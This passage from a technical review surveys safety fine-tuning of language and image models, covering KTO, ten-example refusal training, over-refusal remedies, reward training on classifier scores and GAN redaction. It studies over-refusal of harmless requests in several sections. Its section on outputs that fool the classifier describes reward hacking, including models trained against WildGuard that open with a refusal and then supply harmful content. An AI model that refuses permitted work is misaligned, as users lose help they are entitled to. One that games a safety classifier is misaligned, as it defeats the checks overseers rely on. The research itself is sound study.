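The shape of $\sigma$ limits the size of the gradient. Take an undesirable reply with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda_U = 1$ and, for simplicity, $z_0 = 0$. Its loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 once the reply's log-probability has dropped by 20 nats, and is less than 0.01 after a drop of 50. By then the gradient is less than 3 percent of its original size, so training has little further effect on the reply. The curve is also flat at the other end, where an undesirable reply has become much more likely. That may reduce the effect of wrong flags, but it could also leave some hard-to-suppress harmful replies in place.

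Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs of replies into separately labelled examples and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could match DPO with up to 90 percent fewer desirable examples. But these results concern general answer quality and don't establish how well KTO suppresses a chosen kind of content.

Lu and colleagues' comparison was much less favourable to KTO. They labelled the 1,000 harmful replies undesirable and the 20,000 ordinary answers desirable. KTO did not make any of the four models as safe as the researchers' own losses did, and its answers were also worse. On Llama 7B, a judge preferred the KTO model's answers to a reference model's 35 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the EMD version. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor quality to the reference point, a base model with no instruction training, which is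 easy to improve on.

That setup was probably hard for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO can skip ordinary fine-tuning beforehand only when the pretrained model is good enough. Their successful test of imbalance also used the opposite ratio, with few desirable examples and many undesirable ones. For a developer who already has a working chatbot, a fairer test would start from that chatbot and use its own flagged and unflagged replies.

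### Ten examples

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of examples much further. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on safe replies from one of three published datasets, using either the whole set of about 1,000 examples or a sample of ten. The table gives the average share of safe responses on three tests of harmful requests and attacks.

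| Training data | No safety training | 10 examples | About 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 38.3% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| STAR-1 | 38.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT | 38.3% | 88.4% | 98.4% |

Ten examples from STAR-1 worked about as well as the full dataset. Ten from R1-ACT or DirectRefusal achieved most of the gain but left far more unsafe responses than the full sets did. For DirectRefusal, the rate was 10.7 percent with ten examples and 0.5 percent with the full set. On a fourth test, the samples from STAR-1 and R1-ACT did better than the full sets. Harmful responses fell from 55 percent to 3 percent after training on ten STAR-1 examples, and to 17 percent after training on all 1,000. Results from a single sample of ten may depend a good deal on which ten the researchers drew.

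Training on the full datasets also badly damaged the model's reasoning. Average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8 percent to 18.5 with DirectRefusal, 40.7 with STAR-1 and 21.1 with R1-ACT. When Xie and colleagues first had the model restate the reasoning and replies in its own words, accuracy after training was 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3 percent respectively, and safety stayed at 96 percent or higher. The original replies came from other models, so imitating them changed the model's style as well as its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with text by other writers.

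### Does training only activate what the model already knows?

Ten examples can't describe every kind of harm. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model already knows which requests are harmful and how to decline them, and that fine-tuning only activates this knowledge. If so, the model should sometimes decline such requests with little or no fine-tuning.

There is good evidence that it does. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) prompted base models with five worked examples, two of them about safety, without changing any weights. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B then complied with at most 6 percent of harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that even their model trained without safety examples gave safe answers when a prompt asked for its opinion. It would disagree with a hateful claim when asked whether it thought the claim was true, but would argue for the claim when told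 to. The models that Lu and colleagues trained away from harmful replies began to refuse requests, although the added examples contained no refusals.

*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, went further and used no harmful prompts in training. The researchers took 2,000 harmless items from a medical dataset, replaced one answer in each with a fixed refusal, and mixed them with 5,000 ordinary examples. The training still made the models safer. This fits the idea of activation, since the data contained no information about what is harmful. But a model that had become more likely to refuse everything would also look safer on a test of only harmful prompts.

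Some of the knowledge used in the ten-example experiment probably came from after pre-training. Developers made s1.1-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot that scored 82.8 percent on the same safety tests. This reasoning training reduced the score to 38.3 percent. The ten examples may therefore have restored the effects of earlier safety training, which is easier than creating safe behaviour in a model that never had it. With a base model, which is a cleaner test, Lu and colleagues needed about 100 harmful replies, along with 20,000 ordinary answers.

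Other results don't fit the idea that training merely activates a model's existing knowledge of which requests are harmful. If it did, the model should keep answering harmless ones. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest. After training on ten examples, it answered 52 percent with DirectRefusal, 30 percent with STAR-1 and 44 percent with R1-ACT. So the examples activated the habit of refusing much more effectively than the ability to judge when to refuse. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests and reasoning that leads to an answer, raised the figure to 81 percent. The ten-example R1-ACT sample contained only harmful requests.

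The difference between training on questions and on instructions also suggests that part of what a model learns depends on the form of the examples. Activation explains well why so few examples can produce refusals of familiar harms such as burglary or hate speech. It gives less reason to expect ten examples to be enough for a company's own rule, such as never discussing a particular product, because the pretrained model has no such rule to activate.

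### Refusal wording and trigger words

The drop on XSTest is a case of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests after learning to refuse harmful ones. The refusals in the training data may be the cause. Safe replies often open with the same few words, and Xie and colleagues found that their overcautious models relied heavily on fixed phrases such as "I should not answer this question".

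Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tested this suspicion in 2024. For harmful prompts, their own training data contained only harmful replies to avoid, while the comparison models learned from safe replies. They plotted over-refusal against safety at successive stages of training. With both methods, over-refusal started low and rose along the same curve as the models became safer. They concluded that refusals in the training data are not the cause of over-refusal, and that the choice of method has little effect on the trade-off.

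Kim and Kim reached a different conclusion with a more detailed experiment. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safe replies. A typical safe reply refuses in one sentence, then explains why the request is harmful. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from two test sets.

| Form of the safe replies | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
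|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation only, naming the request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

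Dropping the refusal sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. The polite opening lowered that share almost as much as a refusal did, although it has nothing to do with safety, so the repetition itself seems to be a large part of the problem. When every reply to a harmful prompt starts identically, the model can learn to produce that opening from superficial features of the prompt. Varying the refusal sentence helped without reducing safety on these tests. The explanations that named the request helped most, but with them the model gave a few more harmful answers.

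Kim and Kim also linked the effect to particular words. In one version, they added the refusal sentence only to replies to prompts containing "shoot", about a fifth of the safety examples. The model then answered 72 percent of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88 percent, while the share of prompts about drugs that it answered stayed at 80 percent. The result for "money" was less clear, because the share answered fell from 60 to 36 percent when the refusal sentence was added for that word, but also fell to 42 percent in every other version.

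The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The 2024 experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the safety examples. It does not show that refusal wording is harmless when present, and the safe replies it compared were all conventional. Kim and Kim held the prompts and explanations fixed, which makes their evidence about wording stronger. Their results also contradict the broader claim that the training method hardly affects the trade-off. But even their model trained on explanations alone failed to answer 29 percent of the harmless prompts, so wording cannot be the only cause.

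Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation that covers the remainder. Yuxiao Lu, who also led the EMD work, and the other researchers measured how strongly a training step on one prompt $x$ affects the reply to another prompt $x'$. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similar the gradients of the two prompts are. If both prompts depend on the weights in much the same way, an update for one also changes the other. They found that $K$ was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and that it stayed high throughout safety training. In their view the similarity comes from pre-training. It would affect any loss that acts on harmful prompts, with or without refusals in the data.

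### Reducing over-refusal

Harmful requests contain harmless parts. "Create a fake testimonial video" includes "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the whole request may start refusing the harmless part too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such parts refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. After training only on refusals, a Llama 3 model refused all of the rewritten prompts, up from 4 percent before training.

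Their remedy was to put the rewritten prompts into the training data with helpful answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, using the Llama 3 model, whose earlier safety training others had removed:

| | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: general requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
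| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused: hard harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A small matched set was far more useful than a large general one, although the model trained on it complied with more harmful requests and still refused general requests about four times as often as before training. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because few sensibly tuned models refuse 96 percent of school mathematics problems, and Bianchi and colleagues saw no loss on general benchmarks after mixing safety examples with 20,000 ordinary ones. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

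Lu, Sinha and Varakantham had earlier tried a similar approach and failed. They added 3,335 harmless prompts that contained words from their harmful prompts, with answers written by another model. The adapted model became less safe, and when they raised the penalty to compensate, it sometimes answered in languages other than English. Their added prompts outnumbered the harmful examples by more than three to one and shared only single words with them. Xue and colleagues' rewritten prompts kept the whole harmless context, which may explain why their result was better.

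Lu, Xu and colleagues instead try to separate the two kinds of prompt before any safety training. They first train the model on 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look harmful. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds. They apply this loss at a middle layer and keep the later layers frozen. Ordinary safety training on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general examples follows.

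On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, this raised the share of prompts answered from 34 to 71 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59 to 85 percent for Llama 3 8B. Safety fell by only one or two percentage points. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to the safety training helped less, with 53 and 59 percent answered. The 250 prompts came from XSTest, so the method's high scores on XSTest are weak evidence that it works, but OR-Bench is a separate test. The method somewhat reduced the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred them to the conventionally trained model's answers in about 46 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

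These remedies act on different parts of the process, so a developer could combine them. Changing the form of the safe replies takes the least effort because it requires no additional prompts. Kim and Kim found that it also worked alongside two methods that reduce over-refusal while the model is running. With one of these methods, the model answered 86 percent of harmless XSTest prompts when trained on explanations that named the request, compared with 50 percent when trained on conventional safe replies.

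### Models that read images

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and developers have given them the same kind of safety training, which has often led to severe over-refusal. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, give the example of a photograph of a basketball game with the instruction "Shoot!!". They fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT, which reasons about pictures before answering, on three existing safety datasets and on a new one of their own.

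| Safety training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| Same prompts as Think-in-Safety, model's own replies | 1.7% | 55.9% |

Training on VLGuard made the model almost perfectly safe but almost useless for borderline requests. The datasets in the last two rows use the same prompts, about 4,000 in all, with different replies. Yousaf and colleagues had LLaVA-CoT write its own replies for the new dataset, whereas another model wrote those in Think-in-Safety.

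Simply instructing the model to refuse lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 56 percent to zero when they were in the text, but only from 70 to 52 percent when they were in the picture. Yousaf and colleagues therefore guided the model to safe replies in stages. It first wrote reasoning about the harmful prompt, then revised that reasoning with a hint about the danger, and finally answered based on the revision. It answered harmless prompts without guidance. Compared with Think-in-Safety, training on these replies reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points, and attacks succeeded slightly less often. The model still refused far more harmless requests than it had before safety training.

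Superficial cues also affect these models. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that a model trained on VLGuard refused harmless prompts that began with "Share" and answered harmful questions that began with "What". The paper traces both errors to chance associations between opening words and refusals in the training data. Such a model may do well on a safety test phrased like its training data but fail when a user rewords the question.

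The increase in refusals of harmless requests varies widely with the training data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21 percent of harmless requests before fine-tuning, 64 percent after training on Think-in-Safety and 95 percent after training on VLGuard. The paper's own safety training raised refusals on the same benchmark only from 15.3 to 24.7 percent, though it started from a different model.

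## Using the classifier's score as a reward

A fixed set of training replies goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model produce new outputs throughout training. The classifier scores each output, and that score is the reward. The update then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If a good classifier already exists, nobody has to write safe replies.

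A model trained on the reward alone could learn to give the same harmless answer to everything. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_o$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_o)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the objective aims for

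The best possible model under this objective has an exact form. It multiplies each original probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_o(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term is constant, and the second is zero only when the model equals $p^*$.

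Suppose the reward is −1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other, and a share $m$ of the original model's replies is flagged. The flagged rate at the optimum is

$$\frac{m\, e^{-1/\beta}}{1 - m + m\, e^{-1/\beta}}$$

For a model that starts at 8 percent, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Flagged rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% |

All unflagged replies have the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay the same whatever the value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $p^*$ approaches the restricted distribution.

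This no longer holds when the reward is the classifier's score instead of a yes or no. If the classifier rates two harmless replies 95 and 85 percent likely to be acceptable, then with $\beta = 0.2$ the optimum multiplies the odds of the first reply relative to the second by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. With $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal model would write almost nothing but the blandest replies. Training usually stops long before the optimum, but it still moves the model in that direction.

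Ximing Lu and others published Quark, an early method for training on such scores, in 2022. It sorted a model's samples into groups by reward, put a token naming the group in front of each sample, and trained the model on them with the ordinary likelihood loss and a KL penalty. To get non-toxic text, the developer put the best group's token in front of the prompt. Recent experiments mostly compare samples directly.

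### One group-based update

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the formula for a reply's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

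where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes four replies to a comment and the classifier flags the last, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.75 gives 0.25 for each of the first three replies and −0.75 for the fourth. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. The update raises the probability of every token in the first three replies and lowers the probability of every token in the fourth, with three times the weight. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any token's probability.

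When the classifier flags "Only an idiot would read it that way", training lowers the probability of the harmless words along with that of "idiot". The harmless words' probabilities can recover because those words also appear in unflagged replies, but this takes many samples.

The reward also gives no information about which words should gain the probability that "idiot" loses. In the earlier four-word example, the unscaled update, averaged over many samples, is exactly the negative likelihood step multiplied by 0.2, the chance of sampling "idiot". Training on the reward therefore favours the most likely harmless word, as negative likelihood does, and only the KL penalty pulls the ratios between harmless words back toward their original values.

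### Few prompts, many samples

If every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group gives no direction for improvement. Let $p$ be the chance that a reply is unflagged. Chen and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of $G$ contains both kinds as

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight replies is useful if it contains both flagged and unflagged replies. The chance of this is 49 percent when 8 percent of replies are flagged, 15 percent when 2 percent are, and under 1 percent when one in 1,000 is. At the 2 percent rate, collecting 100 useful groups takes about 670 groups, or 5,400 replies.

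"Few examples" therefore means something different in reinforcement learning. A handful of prompts can be enough, but the model has to generate thousands of samples, and each one has to be scored. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) trained an image generator on one-word prompts such as "nudity" and "naked", and scored the images with a classifier. A developer who can label only a hundred images could first train a small classifier on them, as Yoon and colleagues did for steering, and use its score as the reward. Any mistakes in the classifier would then affect thousands of training samples.

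Choosing prompts that often provoke flagged content makes mixed groups more common, but very difficult prompts lead to groups in which every reply is unsafe. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes/no reward, half of the groups of eight contained no safe reply for the model to learn from. Some versions of GRPO also reward variety, and Chen and colleagues prove that, without a safety signal, this reward spreads probability more evenly over the unsafe replies. In their experiments, the unsafe replies did become more varied during training.

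### Results for language models

Their remedy, Beacon, keeps the groups but adds an ordinary likelihood loss on a safe reply to each harmful prompt. It also drops the quarter of reply pairs with the smallest differences in advantage. For harmless prompts, it rewards usefulness and honesty as well as safety. It applies the KL penalty only to these prompts, so that the penalty doesn't limit the changes needed on harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. ThinkSafe, which supplied Beacon's safe replies, uses ordinary fine-tuning without rewards.

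| Model | Before | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 32.6% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 27.7% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 20.9% |

Plain GRPO had little effect on the two Qwen models, where imitating safe replies worked far better. It beat imitation on both DeepSeek models, but it raised the larger one's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4 percent to 25.6 percent. Beacon kept that rate at 0.4 percent. A developer who can get safe replies should probably train on them, whether or not they also use a reward.

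In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied the form of the reward without using any safe replies. They trained LoRA matrices on Llama-3.1-8B for 300 steps. Each step used eight replies to each of 32 prompts from a pool of 12,000, for a total of 76,800 replies. A commercial classifier called Jev gave the probability $p$ that a reply was harmful, at a cost of about two dollars per run. On harmful prompts, the reward was either $1-p$ or a yes/no version with a threshold of 0.5. On other prompts, the model earned a reward for not refusing and, in one condition, also for being helpful. Each cell below gives the results of two runs with different random seeds.

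| Reward | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 28%, 34% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 23%, 34% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59%, 53% |

The yes/no reward gave no signal for 92 percent of the groups for harmful prompts. The probability reward lowered that to 70 to 75 percent, because it can rank two replies that fall on the same side of the threshold. In this experiment, the extra signal apparently mattered more than the exact target that a yes/no reward provides in theory.

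When training omitted the helpfulness term, a judge model clearly preferred the original model's answers, so a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 did not protect quality. Results also differed greatly between seeds, so a single run is weak evidence about a method.

Over-refusal was worse on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the probability reward, the model answered about 5 percent of harmful requests, down from 24 percent, but it refused 48 and 77 percent of hard harmless prompts in the two runs, up from 18 percent. Penalising needless refusals more heavily is a direct countermeasure. One version of the reward in *InvThink* (2025) subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that the safety judge labels harmless.

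### Sending the gradient through an image generator

GRPO uses only the score that the classifier returns. An image classifier can also provide the gradient of that score with respect to the image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a method that uses this gradient to train the generator.

A diffusion model usually makes an image in about 50 steps. At each step it estimates the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ and mixes back a smaller amount of the predicted noise:

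$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $a$ is short for $\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}$, the factor that sets how much of the image remains at step $t-1$. Every operation in this chain is smooth. The software can therefore start from the classifier's score on the finished image and work backwards through the steps, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the score. DRaFT then adjusts LoRA matrices in the direction that improves it.

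Working back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradients can become enormous. Clark and colleagues got better results by working back through only the last few. On a score trained to predict human preferences, training through all 50 steps raised the average from 0.270 to 0.303, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. The whole image still changes, because the model uses the same adapted weights at every step. On a score that rates the beauty of images, their method, DRaFT, was more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method.

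Clark and colleagues also tried DRaFT with a classifier for sexual and other unsafe images. Given the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits, while the fine-tuned model drew swimsuits lying flat. Clark and colleagues don't report how often the models' images were flagged, so the example shows that the method can redirect a model but not how reliably. It also shows a side effect of graded scores: many pictures of people in swimsuits are harmless, and the restricted distribution would keep them, but the fine-tuned model moved away from them, presumably because a picture of the garment alone scores a little better.

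DRaFT needs the classifier's weights, so it can't use a commercial moderation service that only returns scores.

### Newer methods for diffusion and flow models

*SIFR* (2026) distinguishes three ways to train image generators on rewards. Backpropagation, as in DRaFT, sends the reward's gradient through the sampling steps. Policy-gradient methods, which include versions of GRPO, treat each denoising step as a choice and make the choices that led to good images more likely. For this the sampler has to add random noise at every step, so that each step has a probability:

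$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the model's predicted next image and $\sigma_t$ the amount of added noise.

The third way suits flow models, which many recent image generators use instead of ordinary diffusion. A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction to move from noise towards an image. SIFR uses rewards to train these velocity predictions directly, without step probabilities or a gradient from the classifier.

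Most work with the newest generators is about picture quality. *V-GRPO* (2026), for example, trained the flow models FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on rewards for attractive images that match their prompts. Safety experiments have often used older models.

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Their reward comes from a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. For an unsafe prompt, they shift the prompt's embedding towards a set of safe descriptions and away from unsafe ones, then reward images that match the shifted embedding. Stable Diffusion can therefore get a high reward by drawing a safe version of what the user asked for. They trained on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 ordinary ones.

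On 4,703 test prompts, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 31, of which 27 were feet, bellies or armpits. The reward did not use NudeNet, so this check is fairly independent. The share of images that another classifier judged inappropriate, for reasons such as violence or hate, fell from 48.9 to 18.1 percent, although the unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. A version that used only unsafe descriptions reduced NudeNet's detections further, to 15, but the other classifier still judged 33.4 percent of its images inappropriate.

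FID on ordinary prompts worsened from 37 to 52, which suggests that fine-tuning also changed unrelated images a good deal. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, and they point out that the model became better at drawing several objects together. In a separate comparison, a simpler reward that only penalised matching the unsafe prompt raised FID from 91 to 167, while their own reward raised it to 99 and removed more nudity.

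Han and Li also found that a safety reward must be combined with another reward. A model rewarded only for passing the classifier may draw anything, so they added a reward for preserving the rest of the picture. A captioning model describes each generated image, a filter deletes the sexual words, and the reward is higher the better the image matches the remaining text. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". A further term rewards similarity to a photo of a clothed person. Reinforcement learning alone still removed nudity slowly and incompletely, so they added a small trainable layer that changes how the model processes the end of the prompt. Their method is also a form of concept erasure.

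Learning is slow partly because a reward for the finished image doesn't show how much each step contributed. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) trains a second network to predict the final reward from the noisy image at each step. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, also score intermediate steps, but they keep the generator's weights fixed and train a small separate network to steer it.

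### Outputs that fool the classifier

Training on a classifier's score rewards whatever the classifier accepts, which can include unwanted content in an altered form. Kong and Chaudhuri demonstrated this with a GAN that generates handwritten digits. In their usual method, a classifier lowers the discriminator's score for images of the forbidden digit while the generator and discriminator both keep learning. The forbidden digits gradually turn into other digits. In a variant, they trained only the generator and kept the discriminator and classifier fixed.

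Within 20 small updates, zeros had gained stray pixels in the middle, sevens had lost their lower ends and nines had split in two. The generator was breaking the strokes that the classifier relied on instead of drawing a different digit. A discriminator that was still being trained would probably have detected the broken digits, because they don't look like real ones.

Clark and colleagues produced a similar effect with photographs. They prompted the model for a mouse but rewarded images that a classifier labelled "cat". The adapted model drew mice with cat-like fur and left their shape mostly unchanged. A nudity classifier that relies on skin texture might likewise fail to flag a nude figure with an unusual surface texture.

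Language models can exploit a classifier too. Lee and colleagues trained Llama against WildGuard and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, look for harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed. In one of two runs, such replies rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent of all replies to harmful prompts. Most opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for.

The form of the reward also affected how often Jev confidently missed harm. These misses became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, according to a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard. They rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs that used the yes/no reward, even though the HarmBench results improved. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since people judged only 13 percent of such suspected misses to be harmful in two of the probability-reward runs.

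The usual first defence is to keep the model close to the original with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping training earlier. Clark and colleagues found it more effective to multiply the LoRA matrices by a number below one after training. When they trained on one measure of picture quality and checked the results on another, scaling preserved the second score best. A developer can also try several values without training again. With a safety reward, though, scaling would probably also bring back some of the flagged content.

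Another defence is to update the classifier between rounds. A developer can label some of the new outputs that passed and retrain the classifier on them, which gives it some of the advantage of a discriminator that keeps learning.

Adding a second classifier may help only a little, because it can miss many of the same harmful replies as the first. Before any reward training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies in a test set with human labels. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, but would have missed only about 3 if the two classifiers' errors were unrelated. After training, people found 10 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught at most one of them. A developer therefore needs people to read some of the outputs that pass, although those people may not agree on which are harmful. Lee and colleagues'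 two annotators often disagreed about suspected misses, and they never both judged the same confident miss to be harmful.

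## Removing a feature from a GAN with a few flagged images

GANs are small enough to train twice, once on all the data and once without the unwanted part, so researchers used them for the first direct comparisons between suppression and retraining. Diffusion and flow models have since replaced GANs in most image products. *Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* (2025) names Dhariwal and Nichol's "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" as the turning point, and Shirvani describes the later move to flow models, which need fewer steps per image. Some research on faces still uses GANs. For example, *LEGATO* (2026) fine-tunes one to stop reproducing a particular person, starting from a single photograph.

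The GANs discussed here take only random numbers as input, so a developer can't prompt them for the unwanted content, and the weights that produce that content also produce everything else. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) describes this difficulty for generators without prompts in general. The developer has to define the content with examples or a classifier.

### Three ways to describe the unwanted images

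Kong and Chaudhuri wrote three redaction algorithms, for developers who have a list of unwanted images, a yes/no checker or a classifier with a usable gradient. All three continue the contest between generator and discriminator, but they mix unwanted images into the discriminator's supply of fakes:

$$p_{\text{fake}} = \lambda\, p_G + (1-\lambda)\, p_\Omega$$

Here $p_G$ is the distribution of the generator's own output and $p_\Omega$ is a distribution over unwanted images. With $\lambda = 0.8$, one fake in five comes from $p_\Omega$. The real examples are the training images with the unwanted ones removed. As the generator improves, it produces fewer unwanted images, but the discriminator still gets examples of them from $p_\Omega$.

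The loss also softens the discriminator's targets. Instead of 1 for real images and 0 for fakes, it aims for values such as $\alpha_+ = 0.9$ and $\alpha_- = 0.05$:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[\alpha_+ \log D(x) + (1-\alpha_+)\log(1-D(x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\bigl[\alpha_- \log D(x) + (1-\alpha_-)\log(1-D(x))\bigr]$$

Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the best generator under this loss reproduces the training data restricted to the acceptable images. At that optimum, with the values above, the discriminator gives acceptable images a score of about 0.52 and unwanted ones 0.05, so the generator's loss is always high when it produces an unwanted image. In one test, the checker version produced 0.37 percent unwanted digits without the softening and 0.008 percent with it.

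With a list, the developer supplies the unwanted images. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the list contained every airplane in the training set. This works when the list represents the unwanted content well, but it can't remove faults that appear only in the model's output.

An automatic checker, such as a compiler that accepts or rejects code or a rule about pixels, can find such faults. The algorithm first checks the training set, then draws $T$ new images in each of $R$ rounds and adds the rejected ones to the list. In one test, the rule rejected digits with too many white pixels near the edge of the image, a fault that no training image had. Four passes through the data cut the rate of such digits from 0.11 percent to as little as 0.004 percent. The number of checks is the size of the training set plus $T \times R$. For CIFAR-10, that was 50,000 plus 1,000 in each of 30 rounds, or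 80,000 checks, which only a program could practically make.

With a fixed total of 30,000 checks on new images, small batches removed more airplanes than large ones. Batches of 400 left 0.45 percent, while batches of 2,000 left 1.0 percent. But each round also included a pass through the training data, so the small batches involved 75 passes and the large ones 15. The extra training could explain the difference.

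The third algorithm uses a classifier $f$ that gives the probability that an image is acceptable. It replaces the discriminator's score $D(x)$ with a guided score:

$$\text{guide}(x) = \begin{cases} D(x) & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau \\ \alpha_- + (D(x) - \alpha_-)\, f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the discriminator scores a convincing airplane at 0.8 and the classifier gives it only a 10 percent chance of being acceptable. The guided score is $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.125$. The generator's update follows the gradients of both networks, away from airplanes and towards realistic images of something else. The developer doesn't have to store rejected outputs, but does need the classifier's weights.

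### Redaction compared with retraining

The original GANs had trained for 200 passes through their data. The table shows the share of unwanted images before and after redaction, averaged over five runs.

| Unwanted images | Before | List | Checker | Classifier | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
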